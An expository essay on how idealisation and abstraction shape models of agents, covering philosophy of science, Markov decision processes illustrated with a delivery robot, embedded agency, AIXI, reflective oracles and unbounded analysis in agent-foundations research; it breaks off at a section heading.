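# Simplification and abstraction in how intelligent agents model people and the world

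## Models, idealisations and abstractions

An intelligent agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People are agents, and so are chess programs and warehouse robots. To choose well, an agent has to predict the results of its actions, and for that it needs a model. A model is a representation of part of the world, or of a person, that is used to predict, explain or decide. Researchers who design agents or theorise about them also need models of those agents. All of these models are simpler than what they represent. Computer scientists, economists and psychologists differ in what they usually leave out and which falsehoods they accept, but the most careful vocabulary for describing these simplifications comes from the philosophy of science.

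### Omission, falsehood and inexactness

A model can simplify by leaving details out or by getting them wrong. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, uses "abstraction" for a description that omits a lot but is still literally true, and "idealisation" for one that treats its object as having features it clearly lacks, for the sake of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a stock example of each. A model of the solar system that gives only the position of every planet over time is an abstraction. A model of motion on an ice rink that assumes the ice has no friction is an idealisation, since real ice has a little.

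An approximation is an inexact description of the thing itself. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, explains the difference with a body of unit mass falling through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k a small friction coefficient, the body's speed after time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, the first term, gt, gives nearly the right speed on its own. Someone who uses gt as a slightly inaccurate description of the real body is approximating, while someone who imagines a second body falling in a vacuum, for which gt is exactly right, and reasons about that body is idealising.

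An approximation cannot always be turned into an idealisation. Norton takes a sphere of radius 1 and stretches it along one axis. As it gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. If it is stretched to infinity, it becomes a cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The infinite object is therefore a poor guide to the very long finite ones. Theorists who study agents with unlimited computing power are also reasoning about an imaginary limit, so they need some reason to think that it resembles agents with very large but finite computing power.

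Omitting a detail is also harder than it sounds. Godfrey-Smith points out that a modeller who wants an equation usually cannot leave friction unspecified, because an equation of motion with no friction term describes a world in which friction is zero. A modeller who says she has "omitted" friction has therefore made the false assumption that there is none.

### A delivery robot

A small wheeled robot carries shopping along the pavement to a customer's door. It has to get past pedestrians and learn what its user wants from it.

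Both a theorist's model of an agent and the agent's own model of the world can contain simplifications. To prove something about a robot, a theorist may assume that it always computes the best possible action, or that its computer is separate from the physical world and so can't be damaged by rain. The robot's own software may represent each pedestrian as a disc moving in a straight line. If the theorist's assumptions are wrong, the theorem doesn't apply to the actual robot, while errors in the robot's model can cause it to hit someone. The same assumption can appear in both models, because an engineer's beliefs about pedestrians become part of the robot's model once she writes them into its code.

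An agent's world model is the part that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Researchers usually describe the whole task mathematically in terms taken from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

| Term | Meaning | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything about the situation that the model keeps track of | Its own position, and the position and velocity of each pedestrian |
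| Action | One of the choices open to the agent | Drive on, stop, steer left |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the action | If it drives on, a 90% chance that the walker ahead keeps walking |
| Reward function | A function that assigns a number to what happens, standing for what somebody wants | +10 for reaching the door, −40 for touching a pedestrian |
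| Discount factor | A number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay | 0.99 per second |
| Policy | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | "Always stop if someone is within a metre" |

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor γ. The agent's goal is to find a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ the reward one step later.

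Suppose the robot can take a busy pavement and arrive in 100 seconds, or a quiet street and arrive in 120. The delivery is worth 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 3.66, by the busy route and about 2.99 by the quiet one. A collision halfway along the busy route would reduce the value by 40 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 24.2. Assume that the robot would still complete the delivery after a collision and that the quiet street carries no risk. The busy pavement is then the better choice if the chance of a collision is below about 2.8%.

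The Markov assumption is that once the agent knows the present state and its own action, the past adds nothing to its prediction of what comes next. Suppose the engineers leave out of the state whether a pedestrian is looking at a phone. By itself, this omission is only an abstraction. But a pedestrian who has drifted sideways twice in the last ten seconds is probably looking at her phone, so her past helps to predict her next step. The Markov assumption is then false, and the omission has become an idealisation in the same way that Godfrey-Smith describes for friction.

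The robot also cannot see behind a parked van. A partially observed Markov decision process represents this limit by adding observations, such as camera images, and the probability of each observation in each state. The robot then assigns a probability to every state it might be in and revises these probabilities as images arrive. The hidden part of the state can also include the user's wishes, which no camera will show.

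The robot has to infer those wishes from what the user does. This is called reward inference, and it relies on a human model, an assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on their goals and beliefs. If the user taps "quiet street" in the app by mistake, a robot that assumes perfect rationality has to read the tap as a preference. A common, less strict assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with how good the action is for the person. This leaves some room for mistakes.

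Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses about pedestrians, that they all keep walking straight or that they all stop, but real pedestrians step aside. Realizability then fails, and more data will not help, because evidence can only shift the robot's confidence from one false hypothesis to the other. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth, or when the designer has fixed a parameter at the wrong value. For example, the engineers might fix the user's discount factor at 0.99 per second, when she is out until six and does not care when the parcel comes. She picks the quiet street, though it is slower, because the delay makes no difference to her. The robot cannot attribute her choice to patience, so it concludes that she dislikes busy pavements.

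### Why scientists use false models on purpose

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) argues that a model with nothing false in it would be impractical. For a community of species that compete, age and evolve in a changing environment, Levins guessed that such a model would need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and if a faster one could, the solution would be a huge expression in those parameters that meant nothing to biologists.

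Levins argued that when biologists simplify, they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few parameters that matter for one organism over a short period and get numerical predictions they can test. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism. They write general equations for predators and prey, leave out time lags, and hope that the errors cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur preferred to give up precision, assuming only that some curve rises or falls and predicting only that one quantity will exceed another.

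Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that in some cases these properties cannot vary independently, so the trade-off cannot be necessary. Levins replied in 1993 that they had turned a discussion of model building into a discussion of models, and that he had never meant his list of strategies to be exhaustive. In *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology*, Odenbaugh also argues that the objection fails. For somebody building an agent, it matters little whether the trade-off is strictly necessary, because limited modellers facing complicated systems keep encountering it.

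Levins's other lasting idea is a way of telling whether a result comes from the world or from the false assumptions. Treat the same problem with several models that share a core assumption but are false in different ways, and trust what they agree on; in his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Three quite different models all led him to the conclusion that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He contrasts this with the claim that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations, which follows from the standard growth equation

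dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population, r its intrinsic rate of increase and K the number the environment can support. The claim depends on a side effect that nobody intended: a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Subtract a term px for deaths from outside predators and the result can reverse. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which goes up with r.

In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) distinguishes three reasons for using a falsehood in a model. Galilean idealisation distorts a problem to make it tractable, with the intention of removing the distortion later; the robot's engineers might assume flat pavements until they have a better sensor. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the main cause of the phenomenon being explained, with no intention of restoring the rest. In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several incompatible models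 because no single one does everything they need. A robot could treat pedestrians as gliding discs when it predicts the next second and as people with destinations when it predicts the next minute.

Galilean idealisations are meant to be removed later, but this is sometimes hard to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice on distortions that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole model. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think philosophers have asked for too much and that the standard account of removing an idealisation has itself become too idealised. Drawing on examples from physics, they argue that looser comparisons with more realistic models can still justify using a false one.

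Angela Potochnik goes further and denies that removing idealisations should be the goal. In *Idealization and the Limits of Science*, Potochnik (2014) writes that idealisations are "rampant and unchecked", and that they stay because they are useful. Her 2017 book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, argues that because the world is complicated and scientists have limited minds, a falsehood that makes one causal pattern stand out can be of permanent value. But she requires, in a passage Morgan quotes in a review of the book, that the departure from truth be insignificant, given the assumption's role in the model and the model's purpose. In her example, a biologist can safely assume an infinite population when studying natural selection, but not when studying genetic drift, the random wandering of gene frequencies from one generation to the next, because drift vanishes as the population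 grows.

Morgan is not sure that this is coherent. Potochnik wants scientists to grasp real causal patterns while denying that they aim at truth, and he wonders what a real pattern could be if it is not true of the phenomena. He also worries that modelling a trait as an adaptation when it is only a by-product of evolution produces a misunderstanding, however useful the model is elsewhere. These are fair objections to her theory of what science aims at, but they apply less to her standard for individual assumptions, which is the part that carries over to agents.

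### When a false assumption matters

That standard tests whether the falsity of an assumption changes the answer the model was built to give. Philosophers who defend minimalist models reason in much the same way. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes their view that an idealisation is harmless if replacing it with the correct assumption would make little difference to the predictions. Whether an assumption passes the test depends on the question being asked. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how it stacks, but perhaps not if the question is how it floats. Economists know that people are not rational, but as the blog post *What makes a strong assumption?* observes, assuming that they are explains why people buy more of a good when its price falls. The same assumption would be a silly place to start for explaining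 cognitive biases.

The robot's best route changes at a collision risk of about 2.8%. If treating pedestrians as gliding discs leads the robot to estimate the risk at 0.5% when it is really 1.5%, the estimate is too low by a factor of three, but the robot still takes the right route. If the true risk is 4%, the same assumption leads it to take the wrong one.

The time scale matters as much. Suppose a robot predicts that a pedestrian will keep walking at 1.4 metres per second, but she starts to slow down by 1 metre per second every second. After half a second, the prediction is off by about 12 centimetres, which a sensible safety margin will cover. After four seconds, it is off by more than four and a half metres, because she stopped after 1.4 seconds.

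To apply the test, it is often enough to know the range in which the truth lies, rather than the truth itself. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, though they knew that environments vary. They wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change at all. Levins points out that if the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will fall between the effects of those two constant values, so the founders could answer their question without modelling the variation. Where no such bounds are available, the next best option is to compare several models that are false in different ways.

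Levins adds that by 1966 biologists were asking about environmental variation itself, so the old assumption was no longer usable. A model that passes the test can later fail it, even if nobody changes the model, when the question changes. Suppose the delivery company is pleased with how its robots avoid people and wants to use the same pedestrian model to find out whether people mind having robots on the pavement. The model has everybody walking in a straight line, so it cannot represent people swerving to keep away from a robot.

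## Why an agent cannot hold a complete model of its world

The delivery company could keep replacing its pedestrian model with better ones, but it could never make the robot's world model complete. There are several arguments for this, and people often conflate them. Some apply to any computer, however fast, while others depend on how much memory the robot has, how long it can think or how good its sensors are.

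### The agent is smaller than its world

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses the buttons. If he is clever enough, he can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. An embedded agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. A delivery robot is embedded, since rain can get into its computer and pedestrians change course because it is there.

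A complete model of the street would have to include the robot, and therefore the robot's computer, and therefore the model. The part of the model that represents the robot would have to be as big as the robot. "An agent can't fit inside its own head", as the two researchers write in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of their argument. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of them worked.)

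This is too quick as it stands, because a description can be much smaller than the thing it describes. A program can even contain a full description of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and the trick also works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction writes out the whole instruction. This avoids an infinite regress because the reader uses the quoted half to write both halves. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a programmer can give any program access to its own source code. So the robot could store a complete description of its own software. It could also store a description of the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe, if that description happens to be short.

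Two parts of the size argument still hold despite the objection, and the first is a matter of counting. If the robot's memory has n bits and the rest of the world has N, the memory has 2ⁿ possible configurations and the world as a whole has 2ⁿ⁺ᴺ possible states. A memory that always recorded the world's exact current state would need a different configuration for each of those states, and it has too few. Even with only ten bits outside the memory, at most one state in 1,024 could have its own configuration. A quine avoids this problem because it describes one thing that its programmer fixed in advance, whereas the robot must be able to represent whichever street it finds.

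An agent can also have a description without knowing what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant grant that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Suppose the robot runs an exact model forward to find out where everybody will be at noon. The model includes the robot's computer, which is running the model. If the computer simulates every step, the simulation cannot get ahead of the real world, because the computer needs at least one step to simulate each of its own.

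This also affects learning. A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability toward hypotheses that made its observations more likely. If the robot cannot work out how likely a pedestrian's sidestep was under its exact physics, seeing the sidestep gives it no reason to trust that physics more or less. Researchers call uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. Standard Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that the agent already knows every consequence.

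### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a predictor has to write "left" or "right" on a card to predict the robot's next turn, and the engineers program the robot to read the card and do the opposite.

1. If the card reads "left", the robot turns right, and the prediction is wrong.
2. If the card reads "right", the robot turns left, and the prediction is wrong.
3. There is no other card to write, so every prediction the robot reads is wrong.

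The paradox holds however clever the predictor is, even if the predictor is the robot's own world model. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives the same paradox as the program "if I return 1, then return 0, otherwise return 1". Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently.

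The argument covers only predictions that the robot reads and defies. A predictor who seals the card in an envelope can be right every time. Even a card the robot reads can be right if it gives a probability p of turning left. If the robot then turns left with probability 1 − p, a card that gives 50% is exactly right. More generally, some card is right whenever the robot's chance of turning left varies continuously with p. But no card is right for a robot that turns left for every p below 50% and right for every other p.

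Competition can make a robot unpredictable. Suppose a thief waits on either the busy pavement or the quiet street, and the robot wants to take the other route. They can't both predict each other with certainty, because the robot would then avoid the thief's route and the thief would choose the robot's. Game theorists call this game matching pennies. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better given what the other is doing. If the stakes are the same on both routes, the only such equilibrium is for each side to choose by tossing a coin. A robot and a pedestrian who only want to get past each other don't have this problem, because if both believe they will both keep left, they will.

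Even a correct prediction of one's own choice can be a nuisance. One way to value an action is to ask how likely each outcome is, given that the agent takes that action:

P(outcome | action) = P(outcome and action) / P(action)

A robot that is certain it will take the busy pavement gives the quiet street a probability of 0, so this formula comes to 0/0 for the quiet street. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by looking for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing, it takes the $5. The statement it proved is then true, because in logic a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Given long enough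 to search, this agent therefore always finds the proof and takes the $5. An engineer can avoid both problems by leaving the agent's next choice out of its world model. A Markov decision process does this by treating the action as an input.

### AIXI and the agents it cannot imagine

With unlimited computing power, an agent might consider every possible world and let the evidence decide between them. Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in 2000, and theorists still use it as a research tool. At step k of a life that lasts m steps, AIXI chooses

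aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k. Each q is a program that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards, so it is a possible world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every q that outputs o₁r₁…oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁…aₘ when run on U, a universal computer that can run any program.

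The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum gives a weight to each possible future that fits AIXI's past, and each extra bit in a program halves that program's contribution. AIXI multiplies the weight by the total reward in that future. It then works back from step m, choosing the best action where it acts (max) and adding up the weighted results where the world responds (Σ). Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen: a 10-bit program in which the pavement ahead is clear, and a 12-bit program in which it is blocked. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI treats a clear pavement as four times as likely.

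No computer can carry out this calculation. To get the weights exactly right, it would have to know which programs eventually produce the matching output, and some programs run forever without producing anything more. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell in every case whether another will finish. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a computer cannot even converge on the choices of AIXI as usually defined. Converging would mean revising its answer as it ran and eventually settling on the right one, even if nobody could tell when. One obstacle is that it is hard to tell whether two actions are exactly tied. Another is that the usual formula for an infinite future assumes that the world's program never stops. Leike and Hutter avoid both by rewriting the formula and accepting any action within a small margin of the best. A computer can converge on the choices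 of this modified agent.

AIXI considers only worlds that a computer can at least approximate from below. AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of these, so no world containing AIXI is among them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also points out that AIXI assumes its own policy is fixed and that nothing in the world can overwrite it. If AIXI controlled the delivery robot, it could not consider the possibility that rain would change how it chooses. Making the agent less powerful doesn't put it among its own hypotheses, because an agent that tries every program up to a certain length and running time takes longer to run than any of them.

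AIXI's predictions suffer surprisingly little when the true world is not among its hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant explain that a Bayesian agent gives any sequence of observations at least the probability that hypothesis h gives it, multiplied by the agent's initial confidence in h. If we measure error by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the agent's total error can exceed that of h by at most log(1/confidence). If h is a 20-bit program, the excess is at most 20 bits over AIXI's whole life. There is less assurance that AIXI acts well, because the existing proofs that it or its close relatives do so all assume realizability, and without it the agent's beliefs can oscillate forever.

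Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct repair, which is to let the programs generate the agent's actions as well as its observations. In a very simple world where each observation copies the agent's last action, there are some sequences of actions for which the repaired agent never becomes reliably confident of what comes next. But an imaginary adversary picks these sequences, which are uncomputable, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one. If they rescale the agent's probabilities to add up to 1, it does learn every deterministic world.

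Game theorists had already run into a similar difficulty. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives some probability to the strategy the other is using and responds as well as possible to their own beliefs. They called the first condition a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy because the best response to a set of possible strategies is often a strategy outside the set.

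*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which each player's real strategy is among those the other considers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Suppose the game is repeated, and each player believes the other will cooperate until some particular step or until betrayed, and then betray forever. The best response is always another strategy of this kind. If the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a strategy that neither considers.

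Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that every agent can consult. An agent submits a number p and a program T, which may itself consult the oracle. The oracle returns 1 if T outputs 1 with a probability above p, and 0 if T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p. In the remaining cases, where T outputs 1 with probability exactly p or sometimes fails to finish, the oracle may answer at random.

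Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If T's probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would return 1 and T would output 0, which is a contradiction. A probability below one half leads to a contradiction in the same way. The oracle must therefore return 0 or 1 with equal probability, which makes T's probability exactly one half. With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also proved that a computer can converge on one such oracle.

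Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, report in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem entirely correctly. It had concentrated on agents that pick a hypothesis at random and act on it for a while, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players always respond optimally to all their beliefs. The 2025 paper supplies the missing proof. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use the same device for agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe that includes the agent. These agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. When two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma, each takes its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, so they can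 cooperate.

So it is logically possible for powerful agents to have true hypotheses about each other. However, agents with a reflective oracle need unlimited processing power, as AIXI does, and Leike and colleagues call their own solution "purely theoretical". All the agents must also share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify assuming this of people.

### Too many states and too many plans

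Even a robot with no rivals has to store its model somewhere. If it uses 300 yes-or-no features to describe a street, the model has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the robot cannot keep a table with a row for each state.

The robot can use a much smaller model if it models the features separately. Whether the traffic light changes does not depend on whether the door of number 40 is open. Suppose the next value of each feature depends only on the robot's action and on three features. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, so for each action the model needs eight probabilities per feature, or 2,400 in all.

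Even when the rules are small, the robot's beliefs can take a lot of space to store. Suppose a van hides a traffic light from the robot while two pedestrians wait to cross. If one steps off the kerb, the light is probably green, and the other will probably step off too. The robot would lose this connection if it stored a separate probability for each pedestrian. Over many time steps, such connections can spread until an exact record of the robot's beliefs needs a number for almost every one of the 2³⁰⁰ states. The best policy can also depend on complicated combinations of features.

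Choosing well can be hard even with a small and accurate model. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning is P-complete when the agent can see the whole state. This means a computer can find the best policy in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states, but sharing the work among many processors probably won't speed it up much. That is fast enough for a few thousand states but not for 2³⁰⁰.

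In a partially observed process, the robot has to act on everything it has seen so far. If each second brings one of two possible observations, there are about 10¹⁸ possible histories after a minute, and a full plan covers all of them. Deciding whether any policy achieves more than a given expected value over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and every known method can take exponentially long. Leike and Hutter note that this holds even if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, which means that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

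These results describe the worst cases, and planning for a particular street may be easy. Discounting also makes undecidability much less of a problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a delivery worth 10 is worth about 0.0004 if it arrives after 1,000 seconds, so the robot loses very little by not planning further ahead than that. It still has to plan for the first 1,000 seconds, and doing that exactly can take an enormous amount of computation.

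### Errors that grow

Suppose the robot wants to know whether it will rain next week, and it has the right equations and a computer that can solve them. It also needs to know the state of the atmosphere now, which it can only measure imperfectly. In some systems small errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every two days, a forecast stays usable for

T = 2 × log₁₀(largest tolerable error / initial error) days.

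If the initial error is 1/1,000 of the largest error the robot can tolerate, the forecast lasts six days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would cut the initial error to 1/1,000,000 of the tolerance but extend the forecast to only twelve days. A thirty-day forecast would need an initial error of 1/10¹⁵ of the tolerance.

Many errors grow far more slowly than exponentially. If the robot misjudges how quickly a pedestrian is slowing down, the error in her predicted position grows with the square of the time. While she keeps slowing at the same rate, an estimate a thousand times better would let the robot forecast her position about 32 times further ahead with the same accuracy. Some weather predictions are also useful despite exponential error growth. The robot's designers can be quite sure that it will rain at some point and that the robot needs a waterproof case, even though they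 cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month.

### Logic, computation and measurement

The robot that defies its predictions runs into a limit of logic, which no computer or sensor can remove. The uncomputability of AIXI and the undecidability of unlimited planning are limits of the same kind, because they hold for every computer anyone could build. Both rule out a method that gives exact answers in every case, but they often leave room for good approximations. The grain-of-truth problem also seemed to be a limit of logic, until reflective oracles showed that it was a limit of computation.

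The number of states, the difficulty of planning over a limited time and the work of running an exact model forward are also limits of computation. Better hardware eases these limits, but sometimes only slightly. Doubling the memory for a table of states, for example, makes room for just one more yes-or-no feature. Exponentially growing errors are a limit of measurement, because a faster computer does not reduce the error in the initial readings.

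The size argument is partly about logic and partly about computation. With more memory, the robot could record more of the street. But the added memory is also part of the world, so the counting argument still applies. Some researchers go further and argue that the world will always be far larger than any agent in it, a claim they call the big world hypothesis.

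## Simplifying an agent in order to reason about it

Theorists who study agents cannot model them in full either. Engineers would rewrite much of the delivery robot's software before anyone could prove a theorem about every line of it. Theorists therefore study simpler, imaginary agents. They may assume that an agent has unlimited computing power, that it never makes a mistake in its reasoning, or that nothing in the world can damage it. Each assumption is meant to remove a difficulty that the theorist already understands or can deal with later, but it may also remove the difficulty she wanted to study.

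### What unlimited computing power leaves unsolved

Unbounded analysis means working out what an agent would do, or how somebody would program it, if computing power were unlimited. The usual example is chess.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that there must be a person inside it, and he was right. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that in a calculating machine, every step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other".

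Poe was missing the idea of a search. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer with no limits could play perfect chess:

1. List every legal move, every legal reply to each of them, and so on until every possible game has ended.
2. Score each finished game 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Work backwards. If it is the program's turn in a position, give that position the highest score among those it can lead to. If it is the opponent's turn, give it the lowest.
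4. Play a move that leads to the highest score.

Each step follows necessarily from the one before, yet the program chooses between moves. If each side has 30 legal moves at every turn and a game lasts 80 turns, there are 30⁸⁰ possible games, or about 10¹¹⁸, so no real computer could finish the first step. Shannon went on to describe practical programs that look only a limited number of moves ahead and judge the position by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. By then programmers had found several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program stop examining a move once it finds a reply that makes that move worse than another it has already examined.

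So an unbounded solution can come 47 years before a useful one. The main argument for looking for an unbounded solution anyway is that people who couldn't write the program even for an unlimited computer don't yet understand what the program has to do. MIRI used to choose its research problems on this basis, by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". In its main example, somebody has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible.

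MIRI's researchers would know how to write a program whose goal was to get a high score from an indestructible box. It would be a finite version of AIXI, with every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It would not need to know how a hypothesis works, because it only reads off the predicted score. An agent whose goal is diamond has no such score to read, which creates two problems that a bigger computer would not help with. The agent has to look inside each hypothesis and find the carbon atoms, and the researchers did not know how to write that step. It must also still recognise diamond after it discovers that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons.

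This argument is about understanding, but people often build things they don't understand. MIRI grants that engineers have made useful neural networks without a theory of why they work so well. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth adds that the one-time pad, a type of cipher, seemed obviously secure long before anyone could prove it. Someone might also stumble on a solution to the diamond problem. MIRI answers that trial and error is not good enough for machines smarter than people, because somebody has to be confident that the machines are safe before switching them on.

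### Dropping a constraint

Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2020) had earlier given his own version of the argument in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*. (AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.) Someone driving from New York to Los Angeles plans around the roads and not the petrol stations, because petrol stations are everywhere. The driver of an electric car would plan around the charging points. Computing power and data are becoming abundant, so Wentworth treats them like petrol stations. He imagines having unlimited amounts of both and looks at what is still hard, in order to find the problems that will shape the solution.

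In mathematics, relaxing a problem means dropping some of its requirements. Suppose engineers need a program for a delivery robot that gets the user what she wants and runs on the robot's small computer. If they drop the second requirement, any program that solves the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem cannot be harder. With unlimited data and computing power, the robot might predict perfectly how many stars the user will give each delivery. The engineers would still have to find out whether five stars means that she got what she wanted, so that question is a good candidate for the hard part of the original problem.

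The guarantee applies only to limits on the solution. If the engineers also give unlimited computing power to a thief trying to intercept the robot, they change the problem and may well make it harder.

In the comments, John Maxwell objected that some failures might occur only in the idealised algorithm. His example was Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of weighting programs by their length. Some researchers suspect that a few of the short programs would contain intelligent beings who slant the predictions to manipulate whoever relies on them. Existing algorithms don't have this problem, and Maxwell asked whether every algorithm would develop it with enough computing power.

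Wentworth agreed that a problem isn't hard just because one unlimited algorithm runs into it. A theorist who drops the limits can use Solomonoff induction but doesn't have to, and if another method avoids the problem, the problem was easy. A problem becomes a candidate for the hard part only if no known method solves it with the limits dropped. Even then it may not be hard, since few people may have tried to solve it.

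Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expects most efficient and comprehensible algorithms to approach some neat algorithm that assumes unlimited computing power as their own computing power grows. He would look for the unlimited algorithm first, because it is often easier to find, and then approximate it. This worked for chess, but Norton's stretched sphere showed that it isn't guaranteed to work in general.

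### When the idealisation removes the problem

The tiling agents problem concerns an agent that can build its own replacement and wants the replacement to keep its goals. With unlimited computing power, the problem seems easy to solve. The agent simulates the replacement and the world around it exactly, and approves the replacement if it likes the result.

The ease of this solution is a warning, because the problem had confused people and they are no less confused after reading the answer. The next step is to say exactly what the idealisation removed. An agent would normally want a replacement at least as capable as itself, but to simulate the replacement exactly, the agent has to be bigger than it. If everything else in the simulation takes up a tenth of the agent's memory, the replacement can have at most nine tenths as much memory as the agent. After seven such replacements, less than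 half of the original memory is left.

The theorist can therefore add a requirement that the agent be able to approve a replacement without knowing exactly what it will do. People can do this. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, since otherwise they could have played chess as well as it did, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

A second idealisation keeps the new requirement. Both agents use the same system of logic and have unlimited time to look for proofs, and the replacement takes an action only after proving that it is safe. The first agent doesn't know which actions the replacement will take, so to approve it, the first agent has to prove that any action the replacement can prove safe really is safe. If it could prove this, then by Löb's theorem, which also explains the failure of the agent choosing between $5 and $10, it could prove that every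 action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The first agent can avoid this by giving the replacement a weaker system of logic, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

The second agent is as unrealistic as the first, but it is the better idealisation because it keeps the difficulty in a form precise enough to work on. The difficulty may be a side effect of using logic, in which case agents that reason with probabilities would avoid it.

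Theorists can also hide a problem inside a symbol. Suppose one of them has a formula for a robot whose computer nothing can damage, and she now wants to allow for rain. She writes

value of an action = expected reward + D

where D stands for the expected effect of anything the action does to the robot's own computer. The formula is correct, but she cannot say how to calculate D, which is what she set out to discover. In the same way, someone in Poe's day could have filled a paper with formulas about G(m), the ideal goodness of the move m, without being any closer to choosing a move.

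A good test is to try to write the program, at least in outline. The chess theorist would soon find that they could write a function to draw the board but not the function G. Running a program catches more mistakes than outlining it, but nobody can run a program that needs an unlimited computer, so mistakes in unbounded analysis are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Modelling and implementation

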